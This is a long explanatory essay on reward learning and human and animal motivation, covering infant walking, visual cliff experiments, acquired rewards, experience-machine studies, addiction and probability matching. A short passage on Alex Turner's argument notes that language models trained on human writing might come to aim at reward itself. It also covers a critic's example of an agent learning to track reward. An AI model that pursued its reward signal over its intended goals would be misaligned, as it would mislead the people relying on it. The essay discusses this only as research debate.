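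Parents also hold out their arms and cheer, but their attention doesn't seem to be the main reward for walking. In an interview with Chodosh (2019), Adolph said that infants averaged about 2,400 steps an hour in her playroom, but about 4,000 when the caregiver wasn't playing with them. However, a caregiver who plays may keep an infant in one place. Mothers are less likely to ignore infants who carry a toy over to them than infants who hold one up from across the room. Walkers often carry toys over, but mothers respond in the same way to crawlers who do, so the benefit comes from carrying the toy and not from walking itself.

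Adolph and Tamis-LeMonda also mention a family in Turkey in which several adult siblings walked on their hands and feet, and suggest that a lack of encouragement may be partly responsible. This is weak evidence, because the siblings had an inherited condition that affected the cerebellum, which helps control balance.

Finally, infants may walk when their bodies and brains are ready, regardless of what they find rewarding. On the strictest version of this view, practice should make no difference. In 1940 Wayne and Marsena Dennis found that Hopi infants who had spent much of their early months strapped to cradleboards walked at about the same age as those who hadn't. But Macmillan's *Motor Development* reports that infants develop motor skills earlier in some cultures where parents exercise their babies, including the Kipsigis of Kenya, and somewhat later among the Aché of Paraguay.

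Esther Thelen, a developmental psychologist, found another problem for the strict view. Newborns make stepping movements when held upright, but usually stop at about two months. Many researchers thought the maturing brain suppressed the steps. In 1984 Thelen and colleagues held infants in water up to their chests, and the infants stepped more. Their legs had apparently become too heavy for their muscles to lift.

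Maturation probably limits when infants can walk, and they probably keep walking partly because it lets them see and reach more. But seeing and reaching more doesn't easily explain why they walk in an empty room, where they have nothing to fetch and soon see everything. A reward for moving, or for getting better at it, could explain this, but so could a tendency to move that needs no reward.

### The visual cliff

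Infants' avoidance of drop-offs can look like an innate fear of heights. In 1960 Eleanor Gibson and Richard Walk described the visual cliff, a glass-topped table with a patterned surface just below the glass on one half and on the floor under the other. They put 36 infants aged 6 to 14 months on a board in the middle, and the mothers called them from each side in turn. All 27 infants who left the board crossed the shallow side at least once, but only three crawled over the deep side.

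All these infants could crawl, so they might have learned to avoid drops. In 1970 Joseph Campos and colleagues placed infants of about two months on the glass. Their hearts slowed over the deep side, which usually indicates interest rather than fear. Campos later found that infants with more experience of crawling were more likely to avoid the deep side. In 1985 James Sorce and colleagues tested whether the mother's expression also affects crossing, using a drop shallow enough to leave 12-month-olds unsure whether to cross. When the mother smiled, 14 of 19 crossed, but none of 17 did when she looked afraid.

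A learned fear of heights doesn't explain all the later results either. Adolph (2000) reasons that infants who are afraid of heights, or who know that empty space can't support them, should avoid a drop in any posture. Her team held out a toy across a gap to infants of about nine months, who had been sitting for longer than they had been crawling. When sitting, the infants judged well how far they could lean without falling, but when crawling they often tried to cross gaps that were much too wide. The new walkers who stepped off a drop they would have avoided as crawlers made a similar mistake.

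The infants seem to have learned what their bodies could do in a particular posture. Adolph (2008) argues that they learn how to judge new ground instead of learning to avoid particular places, because their bodies and skills change so quickly that a fixed rule would soon be wrong. Adolph, Kari Kretch and Vanessa LoBue pointed out in 2014 that infants who avoid a drop tend to approach the edge, look over and try other ways down without becoming upset.

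An infant who judges that a drop is too high will avoid it only if she also prefers staying up to falling, or prefers reaching her mother safely. The experiments show that she learns which drops she can manage, but not where this preference comes from. It could come from earlier falls, from the unpleasant sensation of losing support, or from wanting to reach her mother. Experimenters catch infants who fall, which may make the infants less cautious, but this doesn't explain why the same infants are careful in one posture and careless in another.

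### What infants expect of other people

Infants seem to expect others to weigh rewards against costs. In 2017 Shari Liu and colleagues showed ten-month-olds cartoons in which a character jumped over low walls to reach either of two targets. It jumped a higher wall for one target but refused to for the other. When both targets were then easy to reach, the infants looked longer if the character chose the target it had made less effort to reach.

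One explanation of the infants' reaction is that they assume the character maximises R − C, where R is the reward from reaching a target and C is the cost of getting there. If jumping the higher wall costs 3, the target it jumped for must be worth at least 3, and the target it wouldn't jump for must be worth at most 3. So when both cost the same to reach, it should choose the first. Inferring rewards from choices in this way is a simple form of inverse reinforcement learning. The infants may have used a simpler rule, such as expecting the character to choose whichever target it had moved towards most vigorously, although the researchers designed several versions of the cartoon to make such rules less plausible.

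In *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines* (2023), Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues showed 11-month-olds videos of simple shapes moving through a grid. A shape first took a direct route around obstacles to reach an object. The obstacles then changed so that the old route became an unnecessary detour. The infants looked longer when the shape took the detour than when it went straight to the object. They also looked longer when a shape went to a different object from the one it had always chosen. But they showed no reliable surprise on some related tasks. For example, they did not distinguish between a shape that switched objects because its usual one had become unreachable and one that switched for no apparent reason.

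These results show what infants expect of people, not how people behave. Expectations can be wrong, as when adults expect a ball that leaves a curved tube to keep curving, but they can be useful even so. An infant who expects people to take short routes to things they want will often predict correctly where someone will go next, even if that person is acting from habit. And even if people do weigh costs against rewards, that wouldn't show that they are seeking a reward signal. Infants' own behaviour often doesn't match what they expect of others. At 11 months they look longer when a shape takes a detour, but at 15 months they wander around an empty room themselves.

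## Acquired goals, and whether people want reward itself

A mathematician may spend ten years trying to prove the Goldbach conjecture, the claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Another person may send money each month to earthquake victims he will never meet. Infants have neither goal, and an innate drive to do number theory is implausible. If reward explains such goals, it must do so through learning. That learning could make the mathematician want the proof itself, or it could make her want the feeling a proof would give her, in which case she would be content with the feeling alone.

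### Rats that worked for a cue

Rats will press a lever to see a cue that used to come before food. Rigoli points out that they may do this because they expect food to follow, rather than because they want the cue itself. Parkinson, Roberts and colleagues (2005) tested this explanation in *Acquisition of instrumental conditioned reinforcement is resistant to the devaluation*. In Rigoli's account, rats first learned that a cue came before sugar water. The researchers then paired the sugar water with lithium chloride, which made the rats ill and put them off the sugar water. Finally, the rats got a lever that produced the cue but no sugar water, and they still pressed it.

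Rigoli concludes that the cue had become an acquired reward, an outcome that was neutral at first but that the rats came to seek for its own sake. He thinks the cue gained value through ordinary prediction-error learning while it was paired with sugar. The rats stored how good the cue was but not why, so the cue kept its value when the sugar became repulsive.

The standard theory can explain the pressing without adding the cue to the reward function, because the cue's stored value can spread back to the press, just as value spread back from the spoon to the baby's reach. Rigoli considers this objection too strict, because if a stored value could never count as a reward, nobody could learn a new reward.

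The disagreement is partly about words, but it also raises the question of how long acquired rewards last. A stored value should fade when nothing good follows the cue, and Rigoli reports that animals do stop working for a cue that no longer comes with any innate reward. The mathematician has gone ten years without a proof, so either something is renewing her interest, such as small results or her colleagues' respect, or her goal doesn't work like the rats' cue.

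Acquired rewards may last longer when they are further removed from the original reward. In a 1980 study by Robert Rescorla, animals learned that a light came before food, then that a tone came before the light. After the researchers made the food unattractive, the animals stopped responding to the light but still responded to the tone. Rigoli infers that an animal values the light partly as a means to food, but values the tone independently of food. However, Rescorla measured automatic responses to the tone, and researchers have not yet tested whether animals would work for it after the food has lost its value.

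Rigoli suggests that acquired rewards evolved because working out every consequence of an action is impossible, as it is in chess. Someone who simply wants money doesn't need to calculate what it will buy each time she has a chance to earn some.

It is less clear how this process could produce a goal as abstract as helping strangers. In Rigoli's example, a person has won approval for attending religious services, wearing traditional clothes and obeying his parents. His brain might infer that these behaviours have something in common, and he might then value respect for tradition in general. Rigoli says this explanation is speculative.

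### Learning what to want from other people

Rigoli also proposes that people can acquire a goal by seeing someone else pursue it, even if nobody gets a reward. A girl who watches her aunt spend every weekend on number theory may infer that her aunt wants a proof, and start to want one too. He calls this imitative incentive learning.

Rigoli's proposal is difficult to demonstrate because people have many other reasons to copy each other. In 2020 Anis Najar and colleagues found that people were more likely to choose a symbol after seeing someone else choose it. But the symbols could win them money, so they may just have concluded that the other person knew which one paid. In 2004 Henk Aarts and colleagues found that reading about someone trying to earn money made people pursue money more, but only if they already cared about it. Rigoli accepts that this result, if anything, counts against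 his proposal.

Rigoli thinks the best evidence comes from *The Emergence of Conditioned Reinforcement from Observation* (Greer and Singer-Dudek, 2008), which studied six children aged three to five. At first, getting a small plastic disc (or, for one child, a piece of string) for correct answers did not improve the children's performance. After they watched others receive the same item, getting it did improve their performance. Because the children had never exchanged the discs for anything, he concludes that they wanted the discs for their own sake.

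That conclusion is too strong for such a small experiment. A four-year-old who sees other children collecting discs may reasonably suspect that the discs are useful, or that adults approve of children who have them. A better test would copy the lithium chloride step by convincing children that the discs are useless and win nobody's approval, then seeing whether the children still work to get the discs.

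### What reward corresponds to in people

De Font-Reaulx finds it puzzling how reward could both teach people and be what they are trying to achieve. The teaching signal has to be simple enough for innate circuits to produce, but people can try to achieve things as sophisticated as a proof or a fair society.

One answer, which fits the learning rule well, is that reward consists only of innate signals, such as those from food, sex and bodily harm. The objection is that this makes science and love mere means of triggering those signals, so the best life would be spent pressing a button that triggers them directly. A defender can reply that the signals only drive learning, and that people need not be trying to obtain them. This avoids that conclusion, but the defender then has to explain what people are trying to obtain.

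Another answer is that reward is the achievement of a person's goals, including goals she has learned. Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, point out that nothing in nature gives an animal a score, as a video game does. The taste of an apple is only a sensation, and the brain has to work out what it is worth. They extend Keramati and Gutkin's theory of bodily needs, proposing that people also learn set points for things like financial security, moral worth and professional status. A student who has kept up with her work but neglected her friends should then get more reward from an afternoon with them than from studying.

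In *A goal-centric outlook on learning*, Molinaro and Collins (2023) argue that setting a goal also affects which situations and actions a person distinguishes, and which outcomes she treats as rewards. A 2022 experiment by Samuel McDougle and colleagues supports the claim about rewards. They told volunteers that certain abstract pictures would count as success, and the volunteers learned from these pictures nearly as well as from points. An instruction can therefore turn a meaningless picture into a signal people learn from within minutes, although the volunteers may have wanted the pictures only as a way of doing what the experimenter asked.

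De Font-Reaulx objects that the goal-based answer doesn't explain where the goals come from. If people learn their goals, that learning needs a target, but goals were supposed to be the target. He also doubts that proving the Goldbach conjecture could play the same role in the mind as tasting sugar.

Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, offers a possible reply. In his model, the agent chooses a goal g and gets a reward of 1 for reaching it and 0 otherwise. It chooses the goal with the largest expected prediction error, which is

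U = V − V̂

V is the total discounted reward the agent would actually get from pursuing g, and V̂ is its current estimate of V. If a girl thinks a puzzle is worth 0.2 but would actually get 0.6 from it, U is 0.4. U is zero for a puzzle she has mastered and for one she knows is impossible, so it draws her to puzzles she can still learn to solve, as a reward for learning progress would. Molinaro, Colas and colleagues similarly propose, in *Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning*, that people choose goals on which they can make progress.

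Gershman's rule could also explain why people don't decide to find everything rewarding. If the girl made every situation worth 1, she would soon expect that, and U would fall to zero.

The rule requires her to foresee that her estimate is too low, but if she can foresee this, it is not obvious why she wouldn't correct it immediately. The rule also ends the regress only because the agent doesn't choose it. If people have such a rule, their attraction to positive surprises is presumably innate, so the goal-based answer still relies on an innate reward.

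It also fits the mathematician poorly, since after ten years she has no reason to expect a pleasant surprise. Holton, Niv and O'Reilly suggest in *The adaptive value of stubborn goals* that people's attachment to the goals they have chosen can be useful because it saves them from constantly reconsidering, protects them from distractions, and keeps them motivated when there is no immediate reward.

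De Font-Reaulx's own answer is that reward signals are evidence about a further quantity, basic value, which is what the mind is trying to achieve. This would explain why a person might refuse to produce the signal artificially. Suppose a man thinks there is a 50% chance that painting is worthwhile for him. If it is, an afternoon's painting will feel good 80% of the time, and if it isn't, 20% of the time. After one good afternoon, he should raise the probability to

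(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

If he has taken a drug that makes any afternoon feel good, he would have felt good either way, so the probability stays at 50%. De Font-Reaulx compares an artificial reward signal to an optical illusion, which people can discount once they know how it works. Reasoning can also change how much people want something without any new reward signal. For example, someone may want a doughnut less after reading that it contains 600 calories.

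One objection is that nobody knows what basic value is. De Font-Reaulx replies that it is whatever quantity the mind treats as its target, and that this quantity need not exist outside the mind. For example, a man might organise his whole life around holiness, and a psychologist could explain his behaviour even if nothing is holy.

This reply shows that the view is coherent, but the view is still hard to test because it can explain both why a man keeps painting (painting seemed to him to have basic value) and why he stops (he decided that the pleasure was misleading). The comparison with illusions also suggests that a misleading reward may keep its pull even after a person understands it, just as two equal lines in a well-known illusion still look unequal after a person has measured them.

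### Learning to want pizza

The AI alignment researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that reward shapes what an agent wants, but that agents usually don't come to want reward itself. Suppose a man goes out for pizza after work, thinking about seeing his friends and remembering that the restaurant is nearby. The pizza tastes good, and the resulting reward strengthens the thoughts and actions that led to it, so he becomes more likely to think about his friends and the restaurant again. He would come to want reward itself if he had gone because he expected the pizza to activate his reward circuits, but people rarely think this way.

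Mathematicians have proved that some learning rules eventually find the policy with the most reward, but Turner replies that these proofs don't apply to people because they require far more exploration than any person does. A learner that met their conditions would eventually travel to the other side of the world to take an extremely rewarding drug, if one existed there. People never try most of the things they could do, and they avoid some of them on purpose. For example, a man who loves his dogs has a reason not to spend his life pressing a pleasure button, because he can see that he would neglect them. He has this reason even though reward may have taught him to love the dogs in the first place.

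Turner also rejects the argument that an agent selected for getting reward must be trying to get it. Evolution selected people's ancestors for reproductive fitness, yet few people try to maximise their fitness. He accepts that some people care about reward, but thinks it usually motivates them less than the things reward has taught them to want.

In a 2023 note, he limited the argument to programs that learn actions directly from reward, without planning ahead using a model of the world. In 2025 he added that his assumption that a program has no reason to think about reward early in its training might not hold for language models. They first learn from a huge amount of human writing, which includes discussions of reward, so later training might strengthen thoughts about reward that they already have. He says experiments are needed to find out how much this happens.

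The same qualification could apply to people, since they learn about many rewards by hearing about them. A teenager may know that cocaine produces euphoria before she tries it. If she takes it for the euphoria, the reward will strengthen her pursuit of that feeling.

### When planning aims at reward

Turner's critics argue that a simple learning rule can produce an agent that aims at reward. Suppose a program repeatedly chooses between two levers, and only the left one gives a reward. A program without memory learns to choose the left lever, and keeps choosing it after the reward moves to the right, until further training corrects it. Now suppose another program can see its recent rewards, and during training its designers often change which lever gives the reward. The same rule teaches this program to switch levers after a few failures, and it can still follow the reward this way after training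 ends.

People also plan by imagining what might happen. One critic thinks that people who do this are aiming at reward, but badly, because they consider only the most vivid consequences. Suppose a father refuses to enter a machine that would give him a lifetime of perfect experiences. According to the critic, he refuses because the thought of his abandoned children is so painful that it outweighs all the pleasure he would have, and a better planner would enter the machine.

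A difficulty with this explanation is that the father wouldn't know in the machine that his children missed him, so an accurate forecast of his own feelings would leave out their unhappiness. If he counts it anyway, he may be making a mistake about how he will feel. Or he may be judging the plan by what he cares about now, which includes his children. Planning with a model lets people aim at reward, but also at anything else they have come to value.

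### Desires that fit reward too closely or too loosely

In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes distinguishes learning about the world from learning what to want. Learning that Kampala is the capital of Uganda changes a person's beliefs but not their desires. If they try a new activity and enjoy it, they gain a desire to do it again. With enough experience, this second kind of learning brings an agent's desires closer and closer to whatever produces reward.

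A close fit between a person's goals and their reward function can be a problem when the reward function has loopholes. Suppose a woman wants her friends to be happy, and seeing them smile triggers the reward. If she learns that polite smiles feel just as good as real ones, she may stop caring whether her friends are happy and only make sure they smile. An extreme case of exploiting a loophole is producing the reward signal directly.

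If she stops learning earlier, she may keep her concern for her friends, but her desires will depend on which experiences she happened to have first. They may also give no clear guidance in new situations. Suppose her mother develops dementia and is content only when people lie to her. The woman has always wanted her mother to be happy and to know the truth, and until now she has never had to choose between them. Byrnes knows of no neat way to avoid both problems.

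People sometimes prevent their own desires from changing. Byrnes has never smoked because he doesn't want to become addicted. He also imagines a man making progress on nuclear disarmament who is offered a drug that would leave him blissfully content with the world as it is. The man would refuse, because he wants disarmament and would stop working for it after taking the drug. If he were aiming at reward, the bliss would be a reason to accept. But people don't always resist such changes, and many are glad their desires have changed since they were young.

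Byrnes also uses the idea of interrupted learning to explain concern for strangers. He imagines a button that would get his spouse a small bubble tea but destroy a distant planet of happy aliens. He would refuse to press it, even though nobody would ever find out, because the thought of the aliens' suffering is itself unpleasant to him. In his theory of sympathy, the predictor that responds to thoughts about people learns only while someone is there, so years of hearing about distant disasters that never affect him don't teach him to ignore them.

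This could explain why the neighbour gives money to earthquake victims, though approval reward may also contribute. Nobody has shown that the brain stops learning in this selective way.

### Brain stimulation in rats and patients

In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner let rats press a lever that sent an electric current into their brains. When the electrode was in certain places, the rats pressed repeatedly, and in later experiments some pressed thousands of times an hour. In 1965 Aryeh Routtenberg and a colleague gave rats only one hour a day to either eat or stimulate their brains. Some chose so much stimulation that they starved. But when Elliot Valenstein and Bernard Beer gave rats unlimited access to both, the rats kept eating and sleeping.

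These experiments separate a reward signal from its normal cause and show that the signal alone can control behaviour, but not that the rats were aiming at the signal. A rat may press because earlier presses had good results, without knowing what it is pressing for. Persistent pressing also doesn't prove that pressing brings the most reward. In *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026), simulated agents with a button that reset their needs solved a simple puzzle in 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 without the button, although solving it would have earned them more reward.

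Patients can say what the stimulation feels like. In the 1960s the psychiatrist Robert Heath gave several patients devices for stimulating their own brains, in experiments that many people now consider unethical. One man pressed a particular button frantically. He said it felt good, as if he were approaching an orgasm, and he kept pressing in the hope of reaching one, though he never did. He was seeking a different feeling from the one the button gave him.

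In 1986 Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a woman with an electrode in her brain to treat chronic pain. The stimulation also produced erotic sensations, and at times she used it all day, neglecting her family and her hygiene. She developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial, and tampered with the device to increase the current. Her behaviour is better evidence of aiming at reward than a rat's lever-pressing, because she worked out new ways to get a stronger sensation. But she also begged other people to limit her access to the device, and then demanded it back, so at least part of the time she wanted something else more.

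### Addiction

Addictive drugs also produce reward signals without the usual causes, so addiction may be evidence of what people want when reward is easy to get. In 1991 Richard Lamb and colleagues studied former heroin users who could earn an injection by pressing a lever about 3,000 times. The men worked for a low dose of morphine even though they rated its effects no differently from those of a placebo. Unless they were hoping for a better dose, they can't have been working for a noticeable feeling. The result suggests that a drug can affect behaviour without giving noticeable pleasure, as Berridge and Terry Robinson's distinction between wanting and liking would predict.

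People and animals also don't reliably choose drugs over other rewards. In 2018 Marco Venniro and colleagues let rats that had learned to take heroin or methamphetamine choose between the drug and a few moments with another rat. They nearly always chose company. Lee Robins followed American soldiers who had been addicted to narcotics in Vietnam, and found that only about 12% became addicted again within three years of returning home. The change of surroundings seems to have mattered a great deal, which would be surprising if the men had simply discovered the strongest available reward and were now pursuing it.

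Reward signals can teach a smoker to crave cigarettes even though, on reflection, he wants to stop. He may crave one as he throws the packet away. He might throw it away even if people aimed only at reward, because he expects to feel better later. But some smokers stop because they don't want to harm their children. De Font-Reaulx's account can make sense of this, since these smokers treat the craving as a poor guide to what matters. The account is less successful at explaining why so many smokers fail to stop, since they know exactly why cigarettes appeal to them and still find them appealing.

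### Pleasure without pizza, and lives without reality

Suppose someone could have either a pizza that gives no pleasure or the pleasure of pizza without the pizza. Turner guesses that most people would take the pleasure, unless they were very hungry. This is plausible, and it counts against any claim that people never aim at feelings. But pizza is an easy case, because people eat it mostly for the taste. Now suppose a father can choose between his sick daughter recovering without his ever finding out, and her dying while he happily believes she has recovered. Many parents would say they would choose her recovery, so they don't seem to want it mainly for the pleasure it would bring them.

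In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give a person any experiences she liked. She would float in a tank, believing the experiences were real. Nozick thought people would refuse to enter it for life, because they want to do things and not just have the experience of doing them. When Dan Weijers gave students a version of the scenario in a 2014 study, 84% refused.

They may have refused for other reasons, such as distrust of the machine, duties to their families or a preference for the life they had. In 2010 Felipe De Brigard tested the last of these by reversing the question. He asked students to imagine learning that their lives so far had been a simulation, and that they could now leave it. When he told them nothing about their real lives, 46% chose to stay. The figure was 87% when he told them they were really prisoners, and 50% when he told them they were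 really rich artists in Monaco.

If the students cared only about the quality of their experience, nearly all of them should have chosen Monaco, assuming they expected to enjoy it more, and far more should have chosen prison if they cared about contact with reality above everything else. Attachment to a familiar life probably explains part of the result, so the machine is a poor way to measure how much people care about reality. Still, if the students wanted only pleasant experience, it is hard to explain why about half of those who knew nothing about their real lives would leave the machine.

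In a 2018 study by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven, 29% of participants said they would enter an experience machine, 53% said they would take a pill that gave them pleasant experiences, and 89% said they would take a pill that improved their abilities. People may have preferred the pills because they could keep their ordinary lives. Answers to hypothetical questions are weak evidence of what people would do, especially when turning down pleasure sounds more admirable than accepting it.

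### A pill that feels like a proof

Suppose someone offers the mathematician a pill that will make her feel exactly as if she had proved the Goldbach conjecture, and believe that she had. She should take it if she is working for the feeling, since it brings the same satisfaction without more years of work. But if she wants the proof, taking the pill would make her less likely to find one, because she would stop looking.

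A defender of reward could say that she refuses because the thought of fooling herself is unpleasant. That may be true, but it concerns how she feels while deciding. The claim that she aims at reward is about what she is trying to bring about, and after taking the pill she would not know she had been fooled.

The bishop and philosopher Joseph Butler argued in 1726 that when getting what one wants is pleasant, the pleasure usually depends on having wanted it already. A proof would thrill the mathematician because she cares about the conjecture, but most people would feel little on seeing it. Butler's argument doesn't apply to every pleasure, since a newborn can enjoy sugar without having wanted it. It also doesn't explain how the mathematician came to care about the conjecture, though praise at school and an aunt's example could both have contributed.

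She may want both the proof and the pleasure of discovery, in which case her choice about the pill shows only which she wants more. A case in which she would not live to enjoy the proof separates the two desires better. Suppose she knows that she will die within days, and can either take the pill or use her last clear hours to write down an idea that might help a colleague finish the proof. She might enjoy imagining his success as she writes, but the pill would give her far more pleasure. If she writes the notes, she chooses a possible result she will not live to see over a larger reward.

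## Adult choices tested against maximisation

Psychologists and economists can pay people for real choices, instead of asking them about imaginary pills and machines, and compare what those people earn with the most they could have earned.

In a fair test, the experimenter fixes the rewards before watching anyone choose, since an observer who picks them afterwards can make any behaviour look optimal. She also has to know the best policy, which is easy for a game with two buttons and nearly impossible for a career. Finally, she should allow for what people can know and work out. A man who takes a wrong turn in an unfamiliar maze may still be doing the best he can. Theorists often express this allowance by saying that he maximises

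E[G] − λC

where E[G] is his expected return, C is the time and effort he spends deciding, and λ converts effort into reward. *Discovering Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice* (2022) describes a method for calculating which mental shortcuts work best in a given situation, so that researchers can compare them with the ones people use. Without some independent measure of effort, a theorist could explain every mistake as a saving.

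### Guessing a light

Suppose a light turns red on a random 70% of trials and green on the rest, and people earn a point each time they guess the colour correctly. If they always guessed red, they would be right 70% of the time. Many people instead guess red about 70% of the time, which psychologists call probability matching. They are then right only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time, so over 1,000 trials they earn about 120 fewer points than if they had always guessed red. In general, if the more common colour has probability p, matching is right p² + (1 − p)² of the time, which is less than p whenever p is between 0.5 and 1.

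People come closer to maximising under some conditions. Shanks, Tunney and McCarthy (2002), in *A Re-Examination of Probability Matching and Rational Choice*, gave volunteers large payments, regular feedback and long training. All three helped, and large proportions of the volunteers ended up always choosing the better option.

A harder task can also improve people's choices. *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy* (Saldana, Claidière and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which people chose between shapes for money, and one shape paid off 70% of the time. In the last 60 of 240 trials, 5 of 20 people were maximising with two shapes and 12 of 20 with three. Doubling the number of trials made little difference (13 of 39 with two shapes and 26 of 39 with three). Baboons working for food learned to maximise in both versions.

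Saldana and colleagues think that people look for patterns in the sequence, and give up sooner when a third shape makes the search harder. Looking for patterns is usually sensible, because random sequences are rare outside laboratories and casinos.

Feher da Silva, Victorino and colleagues (2017), in *Exploration and recency as the main proximate causes of probability matching*, fitted a learning model to the guesses of 84 people. They estimated that 85% of these people were looking for patterns, but that this reduced performance by only 6%. Continuing to try both options reduced it by 19%, and giving too much weight to recent outcomes reduced it by 13%. A person who repeats a guess after a win and switches after a loss always guesses the last colour she saw, so if red comes up 70% of the time, she guesses red 70% of the time without knowing the odds.

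*Probability matching in choice under uncertainty* describes another explanation, that people guess green about three times in ten trials because they expect about three greens. But Feher da Silva and colleagues point out that most of the evidence for this comes from tasks in which people know how the outcomes arise and get no feedback after each guess.

The woman may also enjoy calling a rare green correctly. She should always guess green if a correct green is worth more than about 2.3 times (0.7/0.3) as much to her as a correct red, and always guess red if it is worth less. A fixed bonus for green therefore doesn't explain why she mixes her guesses, except at exactly that ratio.

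Probability matching is good evidence that many people fail to maximise points in this task. They may still be learning from reward, since a reward learner that keeps exploring or gives too much weight to recent results would behave in much the same way.

### Herrnstein's pigeons and people

In 1961 the psychologist Richard Herrnstein let pigeons peck two keys that delivered food at irregular intervals. The pigeons divided their pecks in roughly the same proportions as the food they got from each key. If B₁ and B₂ are the numbers of pecks and R₁ and R₂ the numbers of rewards, this matching law is

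B₁/B₂ = R₁/R₂, or equivalently R₁/B₁ = R₂/B₂

Under the matching law, a pigeon that gets 40 pellets from the left key and 20 from the right pecks the left key twice as often, so both keys yield the same number of pellets per peck. *When Does Reward Maximization Lead to Matching Law?* warns against confusing this law with probability matching, in which someone guesses red 70% of the time when red comes up 70% of the time. She breaks the matching law, because her red guesses are correct more often than her green ones.

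Herrnstein and William Vaughan later proposed that animals follow the matching law through a process they called melioration: animals keep shifting towards whichever option currently gives more reward, and stop when the two give the same. This can be a good strategy. In simulations reported in *Matching provides efficient decisions*, matching earned about 90% of the maximum possible reward on average. But melioration works badly when choosing an option makes later choices less rewarding.

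*Utility Maximization and Melioration* (Herrnstein, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1993) describes an earlier experiment on this problem. People earned two cents each time they pressed either of two keys, then had to wait before pressing again. The wait after key 1 was always two seconds shorter than the wait after key 2, but both waits grew with the share of the last ten presses made on key 1.

Suppose the wait after key 2 is 8 seconds, plus 0.6 seconds for each key 1 press among the last ten. Pressing key 1 saves 2 seconds now but adds 0.6 seconds to each of the next ten waits, a total of 6 seconds. Someone who always presses key 2 waits 8 seconds each time and earns $1.50 in ten minutes. Someone who always presses key 1 waits 8 + 6 − 2 = 12 seconds each time and earns $1.00.

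In the actual experiment, always pressing key 1 likewise earned 67% of the maximum. None of the 17 people maximised, and more than 40% pressed key 1 at least 90% of the time.

Herrnstein and colleagues describe people's behaviour with a number μ (mu), the weight a person gives to the effect of a choice on later choices. μ is 1 for a maximiser and 0 for a pure meliorator. On this account, a person in the example will press key 1 if 2 − 6μ is positive, which means if μ is below one third.

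The weight people gave to later effects depended on the task. In one experiment, 64 people chose between two coin hoppers whose payments depended on their recent choices. The best policy was to choose the right-hand hopper 86% of the time, whereas a meliorator would choose it about 20% of the time. People chose it 70 to 80% of the time when payments depended on the last six choices, but 60 to 70% when payments depended on the last 20. Their choices improved with practice. In a second experiment with different payments, people came closer to melioration.

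### What a perfect learner would do

In *Melioration as Rational Choice* (2013), Sims, Neth and colleagues argue that these experiments were unfair. In their version, a person who has chosen the better long-term option ten times in a row has a 66% chance of a reward if she chooses it again. The other option would certainly give her a reward, but choosing it lowers the chance of reward from both options later. Most people came to favour the option that was worse in the long term.

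The researchers then calculated what a learner with perfect memory should conclude from the rewards each person had seen. This learner could also conclude that melioration brought more reward in the long run. The chances of reward depended on the last ten choices, which can form 1,024 sequences, and nobody had told the participants which differences between sequences mattered.

So melioration doesn't necessarily mean that people ignore the future. But not knowing how to earn the most probably doesn't explain all of it, because Herrnstein and colleagues found that explicit instructions on how to do so only partly reduced melioration. Neth, Sims and Gray found in *Melioration Dominates Maximization* that it persisted even when people got frequent feedback comparing their expected earnings with the best possible. In *A re-examination of melioration and rational choice* (2002), people chose well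 for the long term when their choices affected the size of the payments, but meliorated when their choices affected the probability of payment.

### Consistent choices

Other experiments test whether a person's choices fit any stable ranking, without setting a target to hit. Suppose a girl takes three bags of crisps and three juices when she could have had five bags and one juice. Later she takes five bags and one juice when she could have had four bags and three juices. These choices contradict each other if she always likes more of either. She would then prefer four bags and three juices to three of each, which she chose over five bags and one juice, so her second choice should have been four bags and three juices.

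The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that if a person's choices from a set of budgets contain no contradictions of this kind, the choices maximise some utility function. In 2001 William Harbaugh, Kate Krause and Timothy Berry gave children and university students eleven menus of crisps and juice. About a quarter of the seven-year-olds made no contradictory choices, compared with more than 60% of the eleven-year-olds and of the students.

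Most adults who contradict themselves do so only mildly. In 2014 Syngjoo Choi and colleagues had more than 1,100 Dutch adults make 25 choices between risky investments. They scored each person by how much the budgets would have to shrink to remove every contradiction. The average score was 0.88, meaning a 12% reduction.

These results are good evidence that many people have fairly stable rankings, at least for the length of an experiment, but much weaker evidence about where those rankings come from. A girl who always takes as many crisps as she can will pass the test whether she loves salt, copies her brother or acts from habit. In 2002 James Andreoni and John Miller asked 176 students to divide money between themselves and a stranger at different rates of exchange. About 90% made no contradictory choices, including many who gave money away. Sympathy, a wish for approval or a rule about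 fairness could each produce a consistent ranking that includes giving.

### Habits

In 2011 David Neal, Wendy Wood and colleagues gave people in a cinema either fresh or week-old popcorn. People who often ate popcorn at the cinema ate about as much of the stale popcorn as of the fresh, although they disliked it. In a meeting room, where they had no such habit, they ate less of the stale popcorn than of the fresh. Their behaviour in the cinema was like that of the overtrained rats that kept pressing a lever for food they no longer wanted.

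A defender of maximisation can reply that planning takes time and attention, so repeating what has worked before is often the better choice. An experiment by Robert Hardwick and colleagues in 2019 supports this. Volunteers spent days learning which key to press for each of several symbols, then the researchers swapped two of the keys. When the volunteers had to respond within about half a second, they often pressed the old key, but with a little more time they pressed the right one. The reply is less convincing for the popcorn eaters, who had plenty of time to notice the taste, though the film presumably took some of their attention.

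### Innate responses that cost reward

In 2012 Marc Guitart-Masip and colleagues showed volunteers several pictures and had them learn whether to press a button or hold still for each. The volunteers learned to press for money much more easily than to hold still for it. The prospect of a reward seems to make people act, even when acting means they don't get it.

People may have this tendency because their experience is limited. Food rarely comes to an animal that stays still, so a built-in response saves it from learning this by trial and error. If so, people should rely on the response less once they have learned that their own choices work. Hayley Dorfman and Samuel Gershman found in 2019 that the tendency was weaker when people had more control over the outcome. The response is therefore a reasonable starting point for a learner, though it still costs people money in the experiment.

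### Values that depend on the alternatives

In 2021 Sophie Bavard and colleagues had 800 people learn about pairs of symbols. In one pair, both symbols could give 10 points, one with a probability of 75% and the other with 25%. Another pair had the same probabilities but gave only 1 point. When the researchers later paired the symbols differently, people often chose the better symbol from the 1-point pair, worth 0.75 points on average, over the worse symbol from the 10-point pair, worth 2.5.

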